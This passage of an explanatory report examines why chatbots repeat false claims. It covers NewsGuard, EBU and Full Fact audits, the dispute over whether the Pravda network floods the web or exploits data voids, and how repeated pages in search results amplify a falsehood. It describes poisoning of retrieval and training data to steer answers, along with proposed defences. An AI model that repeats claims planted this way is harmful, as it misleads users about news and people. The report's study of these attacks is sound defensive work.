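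In the experiment, unlike in a real search, the models chose between fixed answers without reasoning first, and the copies were identical tables. Schuster and colleagues did not test rewrites, which use different words. Rewrites might have a weaker effect because less text recurs, or a stronger one because they look like independent reports.

### Audits of news answers

NewsGuard regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims circulating online. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the rise to chatbots declining fewer questions and gaining access to the web. The rate for 11 chatbots was more than 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).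 NewsGuard ran the test again in May 2026, but its public summary gives no overall rate. Each of the 2026 tests used only ten false claims, so a change between them may partly reflect which claims NewsGuard chose.

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, examined ordinary questions about the news instead in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found significant problems in 45% of the answers, and 31% had sourcing problems, such as attributing a false statement to a news outlet that never made it. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with less than 25% for each of the others.

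Chatbots sometimes give misinformation even after a correction has been published. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about false claims and fake content, including stories of fall-outs in the royal family. Several models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles on the claims. The royal family is among the most heavily covered subjects in the British press, so prominence alone did not prevent these errors. Even when there is plenty of reliable text about a person, very little of it may address a rumour that began last week.

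Two other audits looked at the pages that chatbots cite. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined four AI search engines and classed about 16% of the sources they cited on politics, health and the environment as AI-generated. The audit did not measure accuracy, and many of those pages may be correct. Not all of them belong to content farms. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that the credibility of the sources depended more on the choice of assistant than on whether the user posed as a fact-checker or as someone who believed the claim. This fits NPR's result, in which ChatGPT and Gemini cited very different pages for the same questions.

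The overall rates in these audits combine errors from retrieved pages with errors from the model's weights. They show how often users may get a false answer, but not what share of those errors content farms caused.

### Flooding the web or filling a gap

The sharpest dispute over why chatbots repeat false claims concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that republish propaganda in bulk. In March 2025 NewsGuard argued that the network was trying to influence chatbots more than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard had found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. On this view, chatbots repeat the claims because the network publishes so much text.

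*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, the data void, which is a subject with so little reliable text that a search returns whatever exists. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the citation to support the claim, while most of the others described the claim as unverified or disputed.

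All 34 citations came in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda's stories, and 14 of them came in answers to questions from NewsGuard's test. Questions about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, publishing too little of its method, and counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation. These differences could explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%.

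Their evidence gives good reason to think that a typical user will rarely see Pravda's claims, but it is weaker evidence against deliberate flooding. The researchers expected successful flooding to produce citations on every kind of question. But even a flood of pages on every subject might succeed only where reliable pages were scarce, because better pages would outrank it elsewhere. They argue that Pravda does not seem to aim at such gaps, since it translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They acknowledge that the sample was small and that they could not rule out invented answers.

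An operator can also exploit a data void on purpose. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) notes earlier findings that hostile states may be doing so. The sites in NPR's test look like a domestic example, because few outlets compare House candidates' affordability plans and even fewer cover city council candidates. The sites' operator needed only a handful of articles for each candidate.

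Information about someone like Holt is already scarce. A content farm seeking advertising revenue can fill that gap by accident, and a chatbot would give the same answer as if someone had filled it deliberately.

### Repetition in training and in search

Repetition has a faster effect in search than in training, where a model usually needs many exposures to a claim and learns it better when the wording varies. In search, the copies appear together in the model's input. One page can be enough to influence the answer, and even an identical copy strengthens the effect, though it ends with the conversation.

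Search can also exaggerate a majority. In the earlier example, seven articles gave the true reason for Holt's resignation and 23 gave the bribe, so a model that matched those frequencies would give the bribe a probability of 0.77. If a search system picked five of the articles at random and the model always followed the majority, the model would give the false answer 93% of the time. All five articles would give the bribe as the reason 24% of the time.

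Search engine developers could help Holt by ranking the newspaper that did the reporting above the sites that rewrote it. But the experiments with repeated tables suggest that naming a better source may not be enough if two copies of the false version remain in the input. The search engine should also group pages that tell the same story and pass only one from each group to the chatbot. This is much easier than removing rewrites from a training corpus, because ten search results form only 45 pairs to compare. Like deduplication by meaning, grouping could merge independent reports, so the system would need to check who did the original reporting.

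Blocking a content farm's domain immediately stops a chatbot from retrieving its pages, but it is a weak defence against an operator who can register 36 new domains in eight minutes. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines warn both users and the chatbots that rely on them when a query falls into a data void. A chatbot could then tell the user that it had found only one unfamiliar site, instead of presenting the bribe as a fact. Better ranking can't help if nobody has written an accurate report, or if the publisher of one blocks the chatbot's crawler.

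Pages written for today's chatbots may also become training text for later ones. DFRLab found 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Most of these pages are too recent to have been in the training data of the Llama model DFRLab tested, so their effect on a model's weights is still unknown.

The two routes can also expose a model to different articles for technical reasons. Many pages from Glassbridge, a network of sites that spread Chinese state media, load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run. DFRLab checked several archived copies and found no article text. A chatbot whose search tool opens pages in a full browser could still read those articles.
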